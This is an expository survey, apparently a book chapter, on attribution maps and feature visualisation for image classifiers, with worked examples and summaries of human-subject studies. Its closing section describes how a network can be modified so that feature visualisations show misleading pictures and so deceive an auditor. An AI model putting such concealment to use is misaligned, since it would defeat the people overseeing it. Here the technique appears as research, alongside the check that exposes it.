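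The formula is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies and f(z) is the network's score. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The weight wⱼ becomes the attribution of region j. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image, the number set in LIME's own code.

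LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same attribution, so the map can't be finer than the segmentation. If a superpixel contains part of the hull and part of the water, LIME cannot separate their contributions.

The linear formula is another source of error. For example, a network might give a score of 1 when two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. With all four combinations weighted equally and no penalty, the best linear formula is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂. It predicts ¾ for the full image, ¼ when one region is visible and −¼ when neither is, so every prediction is wrong by ¼. The two weights are a reasonable summary, but each region is useless without the other, and no linear formula can represent that dependence.

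### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard way to divide credit among parts that depend on each other, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for players who share the winnings of a team. Applied to images, the features (pixels or regions) appear one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in the score at the moment it appears. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

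φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are visible, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: completeness, linearity, symmetry (two features that make the same difference to every set receive equal values) and a value of zero for any feature that never makes a difference. Integrated gradients satisfies close counterparts of all four.

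Two toy networks illustrate the rule. Each is given an image of two pixels, both on. The AND network outputs a score of 1 only if both pixels are on, and the OR network outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Network | Score with neither, one or both pixels on | Credit from hiding one pixel at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

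In the AND network, hiding either pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so hiding one at a time gives each pixel a credit of 1. These credits add up to 2, although the full image scores only 1 more than a blank one. In the OR network, as in the earlier two-pixel boat example, hiding either pixel changes nothing, so both get 0. Shapley values average each pixel's contribution over the two orders in which the pixels can appear. The second pixel to appear adds the whole increase in the AND network, and the first adds it in the OR network. Each pixel is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets ½ in both networks.

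The Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they are the same for two networks that behave in opposite ways when a pixel is hidden. Hiding one pixel at a time reveals that difference, although the resulting scores don't add up to the correct total.

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of visible features. With 50 regions there are more than 10¹⁵ sets, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. KernelSHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME with a particular choice of weights:

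π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where k is the number of visible regions and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d. It also requires the formula to match the network exactly on the full image and on the fully hidden one. For the OR network, these two requirements give w₀ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1. The two remaining copies both have a score of 1, and minimising (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² gives ½ for each pixel, as it should. Sarpong and Commey list this among the known equivalences between methods: in expectation, KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values.

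The answer still depends on what it means to hide a feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling hidden features with reference values and averaging over all data that agree with the visible features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 equally often, and the score is the value of the first. For an image with both pixels on, filling the hidden pixels with values drawn from the data gives the first pixel a credit of ½ and the second 0. Averaging over data that agree with the visible pixel gives ¼ to each, because seeing the second pixel reveals the first. This second method never makes the network score an unnatural image, but it gives half the credit to a pixel the network ignores.

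### Random masks weighted by their scores

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, needs neither superpixels nor a linear formula. It fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells with random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random position. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens the parts where the mask is near zero. The network scores the darkened photograph, and RISE repeats this with N masks. The attribution of pixel p is

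A(p) = (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) Mₙ(p),

where f is the class probability, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. Masks with high scores therefore count more. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the effect of the smooth enlargement, A(p) is the average score over all copies in which pixel p is visible.

An irrelevant pixel therefore does not get zero. If each pixel is visible half the time, each of the two pixels that the AND network uses gets ½, the average score when that pixel is visible. A third pixel that the network ignores gets ¼, the average over all copies. In the OR network, the corresponding values are 1 and ¾. Only the differences between pixels are informative, and the difference is ¼ in both networks, so RISE can't distinguish AND from OR by the contrast in its map either.

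Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because masks that hide each pixel independently can make the score jump erratically, and because there are far too many such masks to sample well. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Random cropping blurs the boundaries between cells, so the map looks smooth but can't sharply outline anything much smaller than a cell. They used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, but some maps were still noisy, especially when objects varied in size.

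In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which is plausible but would need to be checked against the data.

### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to search for one good mask instead of averaging thousands of random ones. A mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 (blurred away) to 1 (kept). In the version that Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, restate, the search maximises

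Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ‖m‖₁ − β R(m),

where Φ(m ⊗ x) is the score of the masked image, ‖m‖₁ measures how much of the image the mask keeps, and R(m) penalises irregular shapes. A program computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to the mask, changes the mask slightly, and repeats. The same search can run in reverse, by looking for a small area whose removal lowers the score as far as possible.

Without the penalty on irregular shapes, the search tends to find masks that exploit a weakness of the network and don't show where the evidence for the object was. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

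Fong and colleagues object to the 2017 formula because it adds up quantities with different meanings. The mask depends on λ and β, and nothing determines how to trade a higher score against a smaller area. Their extremal perturbations fix the area instead:

m_a = the smooth mask that keeps exactly a fraction a of the image and maximises Φ(m ⊗ x).

To keep the mask to a set area, the program sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. Fong and colleagues repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image, and select the smallest area whose score is at least as high as the original photograph's. Each search takes 1,600 steps, so the six searches for one photograph need 9,600 forward and backward passes.

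In one of their examples, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. The rest of the photograph may have counted against the class, or the blur may have helped. They also say that no smaller mask would do as well as the one selected. Their search doesn't establish this, because they tried only six areas and a gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the best mask for each one.

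### Keeping the answer and destroying it

The pixels that are enough for a confident classification may differ from those that must be hidden to prevent one. Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of several seals, the classifier was still more than 90% confident when given only the smallest sufficient region, a small area with part of one seal's face and its whiskers. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal.

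The toy networks behave in the same way. In the OR network, keeping one pixel is enough to keep the answer, but you must hide both to change it. In the AND network, you must keep both pixels to keep the answer, and hiding either one changes it. So neither kind of mask always shows everything the network used. On a scan with several lesions, a mask chosen to keep the answer might mark only one of them, even if the network had responded to them all.

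A recent method called SEAMS searches for sufficient regions. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, minimise

average of ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + λα,

where g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and α is a budget that limits how much of the original image stays visible. The image x̃ keeps the selected pixels and replaces the others with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. A is a random change, such as a crop or a shift in colour, which makes it harder for the mask to succeed by accident. On pictures with many identical objects, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask usually settles on one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as a consequence of looking for sufficient evidence, not as a fault.

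For a small vision transformer and ten photographs, the regions covered an average of only 1.7% of the image, and the network still gave the target class an average probability of 0.93 when the other pixels were blurred. But blurring preserves the colours and general layout, so the network had more information than those regions alone provided. Trędowicz and colleagues likewise warn that whether a region is sufficient depends on what replaces the rest of the image.

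They also ran the search five times on each photograph with different random seeds. For class probabilities, masks from different runs on the same transformer had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with only 0.27 between masks for the transformer and a convolutional network. Random variation in the search therefore explains little of the difference between the two networks' masks, and the networks apparently need different parts of the same picture.

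### Networks that draw the mask

A search for every photograph is slow. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network to look at a photograph and a class name and output a mask directly. During training, it minimises

L(M) = λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log p(kept) + λ₃ p(removed)^λ₄.

TV(M) measures how abruptly the mask changes between neighbouring pixels, and AV(M) is the mask's average value. The last two terms use the classifier's probability for the class given only the kept part of the image, p(kept), and given only the rest, p(removed). The mask should therefore be smooth and small, with p(kept) high and p(removed) low.

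The model that predicts the masks was trained on 250,000 ImageNet images for each classifier. It can then process more than a hundred images per second without running the classifier. The masks are less faithful as a result, because the model predicts what would matter to the classifier in a new photograph instead of measuring it. If the classifier relies on something unusual in one photograph, the mask may still cover the object that normally matters. Running the classifier once on the masked photograph would reveal many such errors.

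When Dabkowski and Gal trained the mask network on single-object data and always gave it the correct class name, it learned to ignore the name and mask the dominant object in every picture. They solved this by giving it a false class name 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network, called AHA, directly on the deletion and insertion tests. Its objective is

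λ_del × (deletion score) − λ_ins × (insertion score),

where each score is the average class probability over the course of the test. A good order gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The difficulty is that sorting changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that record how strongly each region belongs at each rank, and these numbers change smoothly. They sort squares of a grid instead of single pixels, partly so that the network can't improve its score through artefacts in individual pixels.

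For a vision transformer, AHA takes 0.016 seconds per image. Three more training steps on the photograph itself improve the deletion and insertion scores but raise the time to 0.547 seconds. Good scores are weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because AHA was trained to improve those scores. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only proxies and also report results from other tests.

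The table compares the computation needed for one photograph, using the settings described above. For SEAMS, it includes the longest and shortest of the four settings whose computation Trędowicz and colleagues compared.

| Method | What it computes or optimises | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in score for each patch position | 441 |
| LIME | Linear fit to the scores of randomly covered copies | 1,000 |
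| KernelSHAP | The same kind of fit, with weights that lead to Shapley values | As many as the user samples; 2ᵈ for exact values with d regions |
| RISE | Average score when a pixel is visible | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| Extremal perturbations | Highest score for a fixed visible area | 9,600, each with a backward pass |
| SEAMS | Small visible part that preserves an output | 6,000, or 600 in a shorter version, each with a backward pass |
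| Mask network of Dabkowski and Gal | Small mask that both preserves and destroys the answer | None after training |
| AHA | Low deletion score and high insertion score | None after training, unless the user refines the map |

### What a complete and linear map cannot tell

The AND and OR networks have the same Shapley values but respond differently to the loss of a pixel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that this problem is general. It concerns questions about how the score would change if a feature rose or fell slightly from its present value, such as whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the predicted probability of disease.

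The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods to which KernelSHAP belongs. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the reference has some weight outside the range of values in question, as a black reference usually does, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

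A single pixel is enough to illustrate the argument. Let its value be 0.6, with a black reference of 0, and compare three networks:

- Network A has the score x.
- Network B has the score 2x up to x = 0.4, and 1.2 − x beyond that.
- Network C has the score 0.4 up to x = 0.4, and x beyond that.

If an image has only one pixel, completeness requires that pixel's attribution to be f(0.6) − f(0). This is 0.6 for both A and B, but brightening the pixel slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. Network C behaves exactly like A for values near 0.6, yet its attribution is 0.2. The same results hold in an image with many pixels for networks that depend only on this pixel, because linearity leaves its attribution unchanged.

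Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the image, some network in the class has both. So no rule based only on the attribution can reliably tell two behaviours apart. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise the first behaviour with probability p, it can be guaranteed to recognise the second with probability at most 1 − p. Flipping a coin without looking at the network does equally well. The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, although integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity.

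The guarantee covers the worst network in the class, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a sample of pixels in 20 test images, they varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether brightening the pixel raised the output and whether the output varied unusually much, then tried to predict both results from the attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to pixels did no better on images, although these three sometimes did well on tabular data with few features.

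These images are simple, so clutter can't explain the failure. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested only single pixels. They are therefore weaker evidence about heat maps read by region, which is how people usually read them.

Despite the theorem, the common methods still identify the score's behaviour correctly if the score is linear. The plain gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change, because it depends only on the network's behaviour at the image. The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as occlusion. A single occlusion result measures how the score changes when a particular fill covers a particular patch.

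For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network on many altered images. They prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that didn't exist. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for a whole photograph the user must first group the pixels into a few regions.

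## What do pictures of hidden units show, and can people use them?

A person who looks at a picture of a hidden unit, whether synthetic or chosen from a dataset, has to guess what the unit detects. Since 2020, several experiments have measured how good these guesses are. Synthetic pictures help people, but in direct comparisons ordinary photographs have helped at least as much.

### Following the gradient of one unit

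The search for a synthetic picture goes by the name of activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, defined its goal as

x* = the image x that maximises h(x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The program starts from random noise. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, as for a gradient map, and takes a small step in that direction:

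x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.

It then rescales the image to the norm ρ, and repeats both steps until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

A linear unit, h(x) = w·x + b, shows why the norm has to be fixed. Doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum, so without a limit there is no best image. With the limit, there is an exact solution. The weighted sum equals ‖w‖ × ρ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the weights, and this is largest when the two point in the same direction:

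x* = ρ w / ‖w‖.

For example, if a unit has the weights 3 and 4 and the image's norm is 1, the best image has the pixel values 0.6 and 0.8, and the weighted sum is 5. Pixel values of 0 and 1 give only 4. So the best picture of a linear unit is its own set of weights, rescaled. This picture describes the unit almost completely because, apart from two constants, the response to any other image depends only on how closely that image matches the picture.

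Neither result holds for a unit deep in a network. The gradient there changes as the image changes, so the search can stop at a local peak that depends on the starting noise. Even the highest peak describes the unit's response to only one image, so two units can have the same best picture and respond quite differently to everything else.

### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on 2.5 million digits, made by randomly deforming MNIST images, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. Their networks were not convolutional and learned to model or reconstruct the images, without class labels.

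Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same picture, even in the third layer. They had not expected such consistent results, since a third-layer unit's activation could easily have had many peaks. Some of the third-layer pictures for MNIST looked like incomplete digits. The pictures for natural image patches showed gratings and corners. The researchers also fed each unit's best picture to the other units in its layer and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

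On natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer produced the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected the method had worked earlier because MNIST and the 12-by-12 patches are simple to model. Pixel count can't fully explain the difference, because a 20-by-20 patch has 400 pixels and an MNIST digit has 784. The variety of the images seems to matter more. This is early evidence that results on simple data may not hold on harder images, although it comes from a type of network that researchers no longer use for classification. Erhan and colleagues thought convolutional networks might still give good pictures for large images.

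### Why larger networks give noise

Simonyan and colleagues were the first, as far as they knew, to apply the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the logit of a class. For a linear score, the solution is I = w/(2λ), which is again the weights, rescaled. They started from an all-zero image instead of noise and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, though each combined different aspects of a class's appearance. When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class probability instead of the logit, the results were less clear.

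The penalty limits the pattern's overall strength but not how fine its details can be. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that the gradient of a deep network often has large components in very fine patterns, whereas photographs consist mostly of coarse ones. Many tiny changes in a fine pattern can add up to a large effect. As a rough example, suppose each of the 50,176 pixels in a grey image has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by only 0.01 in the right direction raises the weighted sum by about 5. The same effect makes it possible to change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

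The noise does activate the unit, often more than any photograph does, so the search has worked. But people can't interpret the noise, and a classifier will rarely receive such an image in use. Later methods therefore add constraints that make the picture look more natural, though each constraint also makes the picture depend partly on something other than the unit.

*Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article on GoogLeNet, combined two constraints that are still common. One is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The other is to describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and to adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. This second constraint suppresses fine noise only if the program also scales the waves, although Zhu and Cangelosi write that it does so by its nature. If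 the program multiplies a wave's strength by s before drawing it, the gradient with respect to that strength also gains a factor of s, so one step changes the image by s² times the usual amount. With s = 1 for coarse waves and 0.1 for fine ones, the fine patterns grow 100 times more slowly. If s is the same for all waves, plain gradient steps lead through the same images as adjusting the pixels would. MACO, a newer and stricter method, fixes the strengths at those of a typical photograph and lets the search change only where the waves line up.

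These constraints work less well on newer networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made pictures for the output units of ResNet50, a convolutional network from 2015, and classified them with the same network. Only 21% of the pictures made with the wave method and 29% of those made with MACO were assigned to the intended class. This can happen because a picture that raises the logit for "tiger" may raise the logit for another class even higher.

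### Pictures that borrow from photographs

Another way to keep the search close to natural images is to generate them with a second network, as Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2016. This generator, G, is trained on many images and turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture. The search adjusts z instead of the pixels to maximise h(G(z)). The pictures look far more natural, but Görgün and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, a generator that had learned to produce only animals might produce a zebra for a unit that detects stripes.

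VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, doesn't maximise the activation at all. It makes a synthetic image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real images:

1. The program collects reference images. For a class, these are typically 50 random training images, and for a hidden unit they are the image patches that activate it most.
2. It records the activations of the reference images in a few layers, channel by channel.
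3. It changes the synthetic image, starting from noise, until the activations in each channel have about the same distribution as those of the references.

The program compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and pairing them in order. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 for the synthetic image and 2, 8 and 4 for a real one. The program pairs 5 with 8, 3 with 4 and 1 with 2. The average squared difference, 11/3, is the quantity to reduce. For hidden units, the program also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it computes with layer-wise relevance propagation. This keeps out features, such as grass behind a bird, that often appear in the references but don't affect the unit.

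The VITAL pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, and asked it to name the class. For ResNet50, CLIP correctly named 67% of the VITAL pictures, 13% of those from MACO and 7% of those from the wave method, compared with 69% of real photographs. The older wave method also did poorly on simple data. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, CLIP correctly named 11% of the wave pictures and 78% of the VITAL pictures.

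Matching the distributions ignores where each activation occurs, so objects can have parts in the wrong places, as happened with an ambulance and a Persian cat. The more serious concern is how much of the picture comes from the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images of other classes to the references, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet50 was unchanged and still assigned almost every picture to the intended class. So VITAL pictures are recognisable partly because of information from the selected photographs, which may include things the network ignores.

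Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, approach the same trade-off through probability. Instead of a single best image, they want a range of images that is as close as possible to natural photographs while reaching a chosen average activation. They prove that the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose 99% of images have an activation of 0 and 1% have an activation of 3. With β = 1, the second kind makes up 17% of the new collection, and with β = 2 it makes up 80%. An image with no chance of occurring in nature never appears, however strongly it would activate the unit.

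Zhou and colleagues draw such images with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, their program, EnergyDPS, estimates what the finished picture will look like, computes the activation for that estimate, and shifts the unfinished picture to raise the activation. They acknowledge that this process is slow and that favoring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The diffusion model also reintroduces the problem of the generator, because its own training determines which images it treats as natural.

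### Real photographs and labelled concepts

A much simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep those that activate the unit most. These images are natural, and anyone can check their activations. But Erhan and colleagues pointed out that no rule determines how many photographs to keep, and that it can be hard to tell what they have in common or which part of each one mattered. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the top photographs will mostly show whole dogs. Görgün and colleagues crop the images into patches before ranking them, which narrows down which part of the image mattered.

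The selection also depends on the dataset, which may contain no good example of the pattern a unit detects, or so many near-identical ones that the top images show only one variant. Zhou and colleagues point out that high activations are rare, so most photographs above a cut-off lie just above it, and a small change to the cut-off changes much of the selection. Synthetic pictures and top photographs both show only extremes, so neither reveals a pattern that activates the unit at, say, 70% of its maximum.

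Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the viewer's guess with a comparison to labels. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. The program enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of each image, marks the places where the activation is unusually high, and measures how well they overlap with each outlined concept:

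overlap = (area in both) / (area in at least one).

If the unit is active on 100 pixels, the outline of a lamp covers 150, and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. The concept with the highest overlap across the dataset becomes the unit's label. Researchers can therefore examine thousands of units without asking anyone to interpret pictures. However, the method can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A unit that detects an unlabelled texture will get either no label or the name of something that tends to have that texture.

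### Units that respond to unrelated things

All of these methods are easiest to interpret when a unit detects one thing, but many units detect several. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Görgün and colleagues show four channels in ResNet50 that each respond to unrelated things. One responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and racing cars, a third to abacuses and bell peppers, and the fourth to submarines, bottles of lotion and a bird called the bulbul.

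Activation maximisation can mislead in two ways when a unit responds to two unrelated patterns. Let a and b be the strengths of the patterns in an image, with a² + b² fixed at 1. If the unit adds the two strengths, the best image contains both patterns at 0.71, for a total of 1.41, whereas either pattern alone gives 1. The picture is then a blend that resembles nothing in the dataset. If the unit instead takes the larger of the two strengths, the best image contains only one pattern, which depends on the starting noise, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect the other. The top photographs may include both kinds, or only one if its activations are slightly higher, and a single label from Network Dissection leaves out the second meaning.

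One solution is to make several pictures per unit, starting from different groups of photographs that activate it. Another is to look for directions, which combine many units, instead of single units, hoping that each direction has one meaning. Zhou and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. Görgün and colleagues made pictures of directions found by a different method, CRAFT. They interpreted the five most important directions for "rabbit" as face, ear, fur, grass and surface. If they were right about grass, the network had learned to associate rabbits with it, much as the classifiers discussed earlier associated boats with water. But the researchers chose these names, which are guesses like any other interpretation of a picture.

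Even a unit with one clear meaning responds to a wide range of images, and its best picture doesn't show which changes the unit tolerates. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) developed a method that starts from the best picture and looks for images that differ from it as much as possible while keeping the unit's activation close to its original level. For the class outputs of ResNet50, measuring the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while measuring it in the middle and late layers mainly changed texture and pose.

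Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to name the objects in the altered images, choosing from 12 options. When the differences were measured in deeper layers, the images became easier to recognise for an ordinary ResNet50 but harder for a version trained to resist adversarial examples. They conclude that such training makes a network more like human vision at the level of pixels, but not in its deeper layers.

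### Can people predict what a unit will do?

An interpretation of a unit is useful only if it helps someone predict how the unit will respond to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether reference images help people make such predictions for channels from many layers of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were synthetic in one condition, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and photographs from ImageNet in another.

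In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of the trials with synthetic references and 92% of those with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, found a larger gap for the same arrangement, 72% for synthetic references and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers had chosen the channels at random or for their clear pictures, which partly addresses the concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

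Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that people want to understand how networks respond to real images. That seems fair, but participants can do the task without knowing what causes the activation. If all nine references show a dog on grass, a participant can choose the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel detects the dog or the grass. Synthetic pictures are supposed to show the cause better, since *Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely occurs alongside it.

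In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a 90-by-90-pixel square, trying every position to find the one that lowered the activation most and the one that lowered it least. Participants saw both covered versions and chose the one that still activated the channel more. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered.

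The researchers recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each of five main conditions, and also took the test themselves as experts. One group saw no reference images, and the other four saw synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The table shows the results alongside those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

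| Reference images | Which new photograph activates the channel? | Which covered version still activates it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred images | 92% (plain photographs only) | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures raised accuracy by 7 percentage points over no references, and the alternatives raised it by 6 or 7. The experts showed the same pattern, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why synthetic pictures helped little or no more than the alternatives. The advantage that photographs had in the earlier test also disappeared, which suggests that part of it came from matching whole scenes. People reached 60% accuracy with no references, as some trials can be solved by common sense, for example by assuming that a square over plain sky has little effect.

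Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, so larger networks trained on more data might have clearer units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment of this kind on nine networks, using both synthetic pictures and photographs as explanations. Neither a larger network nor a larger dataset made units easier to interpret, and the most recent networks appeared harder to interpret than older ones.

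Newer methods have done better in their inventors' own studies. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate pictures from 1 to 5 and, separately, to describe a picture in their own words. Pictures from their method, VITAL, got the highest ratings, and people's descriptions of them were clearly the closest to the correct class name. In a multiple-choice test with 42 people and nine hidden units, participants answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the wave method.

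These results show that people recognise VITAL pictures more easily, but are weaker evidence that the pictures explain the units. In one rating task, people judged how well a picture matched the image patches that activate the unit most. VITAL builds its pictures from such patches, so it should do well whether or not the unit uses everything in them. The accuracies are also only for synthetic methods. Since photographs beat synthetic pictures in 2020, the obvious control would be to show people the patches themselves.

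Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller blinded study of 100 directions in the vision model DINOv3, with four human and two AI raters. Each rater saw four pictures per direction, described what they had in common, and scored from 1 to 4 how clear it was. The average human score was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator with text. The comparison was fairly well controlled, because the researchers adjusted each method to reach similar activations. But a clear picture can lead to a wrong prediction, and this study, unlike those of 2020 and 2021, didn't include a prediction task.

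### Networks built to mislead the viewer

People might do poorly in these tests because they misread accurate pictures, or because the pictures are wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the second possibility by modifying GoogLeNet so that activation maximisation produces a picture of a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs.

The trick relies on a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Such a classifier is easy to train because activation maximisation starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. Let F be the activation of the original feather unit, D that of a donut unit, and k a large number. The new unit's output can be written as

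A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1. The first term is then zero, because k is larger than D, and the second is F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the first term is D and the second is zero. Gradient ascent on A from random noise will therefore move towards the best picture of a donut, although donuts don't affect A in any photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for all the units in the last layer and could give each one any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay at zero for all ordinary photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that synthetic images reach. They used it to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in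 accuracy.

Nobody would build such a network by accident, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that the scenario is rarely plausible. It could matter if a company wanted to hide something from an auditor who relied on these pictures. But the auditor could easily guard against this by checking which photographs activate the modified units most. The units respond to photographs as before, so those photographs would still show feathers.

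Geirhos and colleagues proposed a layer-by-layer check for whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, which is the more important question. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, while a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane should share fewer. If the synthetic picture for "cat" is a good explanation, it should activate similar units to photographs of cats. They found that the network processes synthetic pictures largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

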